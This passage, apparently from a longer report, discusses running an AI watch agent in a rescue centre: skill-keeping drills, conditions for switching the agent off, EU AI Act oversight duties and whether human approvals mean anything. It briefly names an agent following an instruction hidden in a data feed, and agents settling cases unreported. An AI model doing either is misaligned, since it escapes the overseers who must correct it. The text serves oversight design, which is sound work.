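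Neither study is about control rooms. Airport Industry-News' *EASA releases research survey on AI ethics in aviation* describes an official survey in which people who work in aviation also worried about de-skilling, but the survey recorded their opinions and did not measure any loss of skill. Still, a watch officer's work resembles colonoscopy in one important way, because both consist largely of noticing things on a screen that an aid would otherwise point out.

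Officers can keep up their skills through drills without the agent, and one watch a month each seems a reasonable start. On a real night, the centre can hide the agent from the officer and send its urgent findings to the supervisor, as in silent running, so that the drill leaves nobody at sea worse off. The centre should score each drill the same way as the original tests of officers working alone. If officers who used to find 8 of 10 planted problems now find 6, the centre's fallback is weaker than it was. New officers need more of these watches, and should do their first months mainly without the agent.

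### Switching it off

The officer on watch needs the power to switch the agent off at any time, without giving a reason first. Other conditions should not depend on anyone's judgement at three in the morning:

- If a feed has been dead for longer than its limit, the agent stops sending alerts that rest on it, and the display shows this.
- If the agent's answers take longer than the freshness limit allows, it stops sending alerts altogether.
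- If the model version has changed without a retest, or the agent has followed an instruction hidden in a feed, the centre switches it off.
- If officers approve most of the planted wrong messages, the agent goes back to answering on request.
- If the agent misses five or more of the last month's 30 test items, it goes back to silent running.

The last limit allows for chance. An agent that normally misses 5 per cent of test items has a less than 2 per cent chance of missing five or more out of 30, so with monthly counts the centre would withdraw a sound agent about once in five years. If the true miss rate had risen to 20 per cent, the centre would withdraw the agent in the first month about three times in four. A stricter rule would catch more of these declines, but officers would soon stop taking it seriously.

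Switching off the agent is easier than taking over its work. If the agent has been tracking overdue calls by itself all night and is switched off at 02:12, the officer doesn't know which calls are outstanding. Ordinary software should therefore keep a plain list, outside the agent, of every promised call, unresolved contradiction and person in possible danger. The officer can then see at once that a skipper promised to call by 02:10, instead of reading back through the log.

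When the agent is withdrawn, officers go back to the old way of working, in a fixed order: calls due, people who may be in danger, open contradictions, then everything else. They should practise this in a drill by switching the agent off. They should also phone the second officer during the drill, because a centre that has cut its night staff since the agent arrived can no longer go back to working the old way. Once the cause of the withdrawal is known, somebody other than the officer on watch should decide when to bring the agent back, and it should run silently for the first few watches.

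### The legal duties in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, contains a duty of human oversight that is on the books but does not apply yet. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Suppliers of high-risk systems must provide them in such a way that the people who oversee them can

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it misbehaves,
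- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the article calls automation bias,
- interpret the output correctly,
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output, and
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a safe state.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. A system already in use by the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A state coastguard that installs an agent in 2027 therefore has until 2030 at the latest, but it would be wise to plan for an earlier date, since a new model might count as a significant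 change.

Whether a watch agent is high-risk under the Act depends on its purpose. Annex III lists safety components in critical infrastructure. It also lists systems that set priorities for dispatching emergency services, which probably covers an agent that ranks boats in distress. The July amendment excludes software meant solely to assist users from the definition of a safety component, but a system meant to prevent or reduce risks to people's safety still counts. A power station's watch agent would probably count, because the main reason for having one is to warn of danger. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes.

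*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal article from 2025, criticises the Act for concentrating on suppliers and not adequately addressing design and the work setting as causes of automation bias. This criticism seems right for a rescue centre, because a supplier can warn officers about over-reliance, but the centre decides how many messages and telephones one officer handles.

A US federal regulation in the eCFR requires one class of reactor to have a licensed operator directly supervise any alteration of the core, such as loading fuel. The plant may not give that person any other duty at the time. The rule does not concern AI, but a centre could copy it for its most serious approvals by having somebody else take the phones while the officer decides on a launch.

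In aviation, the rules for AI are still proposals. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, writes that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It proposes that a tool may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but does need it if they rely on the output without doing so. Under that proposal, a tool that did not need qualification would need it once officers drifted into approving everything, even if the software had not changed.

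### Does a human approval mean anything?

Many critics think an approval step can be worse than none. An officer who clicks through 40 recommendations an hour has little control over them, but if acting on one kills somebody, the log will show that the officer approved it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, because the person absorbs the blame for a failure as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

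Davidovic's further argument applies even to officers who check carefully. An agent with initiative decides which sources to consult, when it has enough information and when to involve a person. The person judges only what the agent brings, and has no control over the cases it settles alone. Davidovic considers banning such agents from fusing battlefield data and managing battles, but rejects a ban as unrealistic. US policy is moving the other way. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" in targeting doctrine it revised in April 2026. Officials replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, the same assurance that accompanied Agent Network, but the critics' complaint is about what that human can do.

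One better reply is that control is a matter of degree and a centre can measure it. The officer who reads about the drifting boat has most of an hour, a radio to call the skipper, and the authority to say no. The centre can test whether officers use these by planting wrong messages. If officers almost never catch them, their approval is nominal, and the centre should either take the task away from the agent or openly let the agent do it without approval and accept responsibility for the result. This reply works much less well for decisions that take seconds, where there may be nothing to measure except how fast the officer clicks. It also doesn't answer Davidovic's point unless the centre audits what the agent did not report, which is one purpose of the test items.

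Another reply is to shift responsibility for oversight from individuals to institutions. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a proposal to do this by Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy. An institution would have to justify using a system and evaluate it, and the system would need democratic review and approval. This puts the burden on the people who choose the thresholds and the staffing. But no committee would be available to stop a launch that the agent wrongly proposes at 02:21, so institutional oversight can't replace an officer who is able to refuse.

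The two can be combined if the centre writes down beforehand who answers for what. An officer answers for ignoring evidence that was on the screen when there was time to read it. The centre answers for the number of items, the staffing, the thresholds and the decision to keep the agent running. The supplier answers for changes it didn't announce. If an accident follows an approval that the officer had eight seconds to give, the inquiry should start with the centre.
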